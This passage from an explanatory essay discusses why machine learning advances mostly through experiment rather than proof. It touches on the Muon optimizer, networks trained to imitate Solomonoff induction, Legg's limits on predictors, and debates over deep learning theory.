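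This rule has a simple derivation. Suppose we want the step D that reduces the error most, but limit how much D can stretch any input to the matrix. We can write the gradient as G = USVᵀ, where U and V contain the directions and S their strengths. To a first approximation, the error changes by the sum of the products of matching entries of G and D. Under the limit, this sum is lowest when D is a negative multiple of UVᵀ, which is G with all its strengths set to 1. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse gave a similar analysis in 2024 and pointed to a quick way to compute the step with a few matrix multiplications.

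The rest of the work was experimental. Jordan adjusted the numbers in that computation for speed, accepting strengths that are only roughly equal, and showed Muon's value in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In 2025 the company Moonshot AI changed the size of Muon's steps and added a pull towards zero, and reported that Muon then needed only about half as much computation as AdamW for the same result in larger models. The derivation explains why the step is sensible, but it can't be used to predict how much faster a language model will train, since that depends on the text and on how errors change over billions of steps.

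### Networks trained to imitate Solomonoff's method

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to approximate Solomonoff's predictions by training neural networks. They generated random programs, ran each for a limited time, and trained the networks to predict the next symbol of the output. A network that minimizes its average log loss on such data has to weigh each possible program by how often it occurs, and short programs occur more often if the programs are random strings of symbols. The best possible network would therefore make Solomonoff's predictions, apart from the limits on program length and running time.

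Real networks only approximate the best possible predictor, and nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions to measure how close they come. The researchers therefore also trained networks on simpler sources, for which the best predictions are known. Some of these were random sources that context tree weighting can handle, and the better networks came close to its performance. On the random programs, larger networks did better than smaller ones, and training on these programs also helped them predict other kinds of sequences.

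The mathematics thus describes a perfectly trained network, so trials are needed to see what an actual one does. Peter Bloem took the idea further in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), training a network on randomly generated computations before training it on real data. The early training helped, even though it included no real data.

Sterkenburg criticizes the theory behind this work. Grau-Moya and colleagues write that Solomonoff's method "arguably solved the century-old induction problem". Sterkenburg counters with what he calls a basic lesson of machine learning, that there is no "free lunch". Every learning algorithm relies on assumptions that help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. The choice of programming language for the random programs and the time limit are both such assumptions.

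These networks also fall far short of P_n for large n. A predictor that bases each guess only on a fixed number of the most recent symbols, such as a transformer (the usual design for language models) with a fixed window, can learn only sequences that eventually repeat the same block forever. It never learns the Thue–Morse sequence, for instance, which a very short program can generate.

The same is true of any predictor with a fixed amount of memory. Even for fairly small n, every predictor in P_n has memory that can grow without limit. Legg's repeating-block predictor is a few hundred bits long, yet it learns sequences that a network with a window of a million symbols does not, because the blocks it can learn may be any length.

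### Why experiment dominates

Experiment played a part in all of these discoveries and was decisive in most. However, this is not evidence for the unprovability theorem. None of the systems needs a predictor beyond the threshold to do its job, and the networks with a fixed memory certainly aren't such predictors, so incompleteness cannot be the reason people relied on tests.

Another reason is that tests often take less work than proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced its results in two weeks of computing, whereas no one knows how to begin proving that a new editing feature will help a language model repair software. The interaction between a program and billions of trained parameters is also hard to analyze, even when each part is simple.

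Researchers also lack an adequate theory of why learning algorithms work on new data. Statistical guarantees for a learner often depend on how many different patterns it could fit. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image-recognition networks can learn a large set of photographs perfectly even when the labels are random. The same networks do well on new photographs when trained with correct labels, so guarantees of this type are almost uninformative about them. A better theory would have to take into account the data and how training picks one solution among many.

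Researchers disagree about whether such a theory will come. Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in a 2017 prize lecture and called for more rigor. Yann LeCun objected to the comparison, but he didn't think theory was hopeless. He pointed out that engineering has usually come before theory, as with the steam engine, which people built long before thermodynamics explained it.

In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin use methods from physics to analyze neural networks. A network with infinitely wide layers can be solved exactly, so they treat a real network as a small departure from this case and calculate corrections that depend on the ratio of its depth to its width. A theory like this describes typical networks, much as thermodynamics describes a gas without following each molecule. Legg's theorem doesn't rule it out, because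 it doesn't need to prove that a single predictor works on every sequence in C_n.

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, called the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and argued that people should build only the general methods that can find and capture this complexity. He was arguing against putting human knowledge into AI systems by hand, so his view is compatible with a short theory of the learning methods themselves. In their work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues go further in one respect by doubting that anyone can prove in practice which changes to a learning system will help.

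Legg's 2008 thesis is more open on this point than his first report. He wrote that, with the right theoretical insight, neural networks or any of a dozen other techniques might suddenly advance dramatically. He considered some progress in all of them nearly certain, but thought nobody could predict when a real breakthrough would come.
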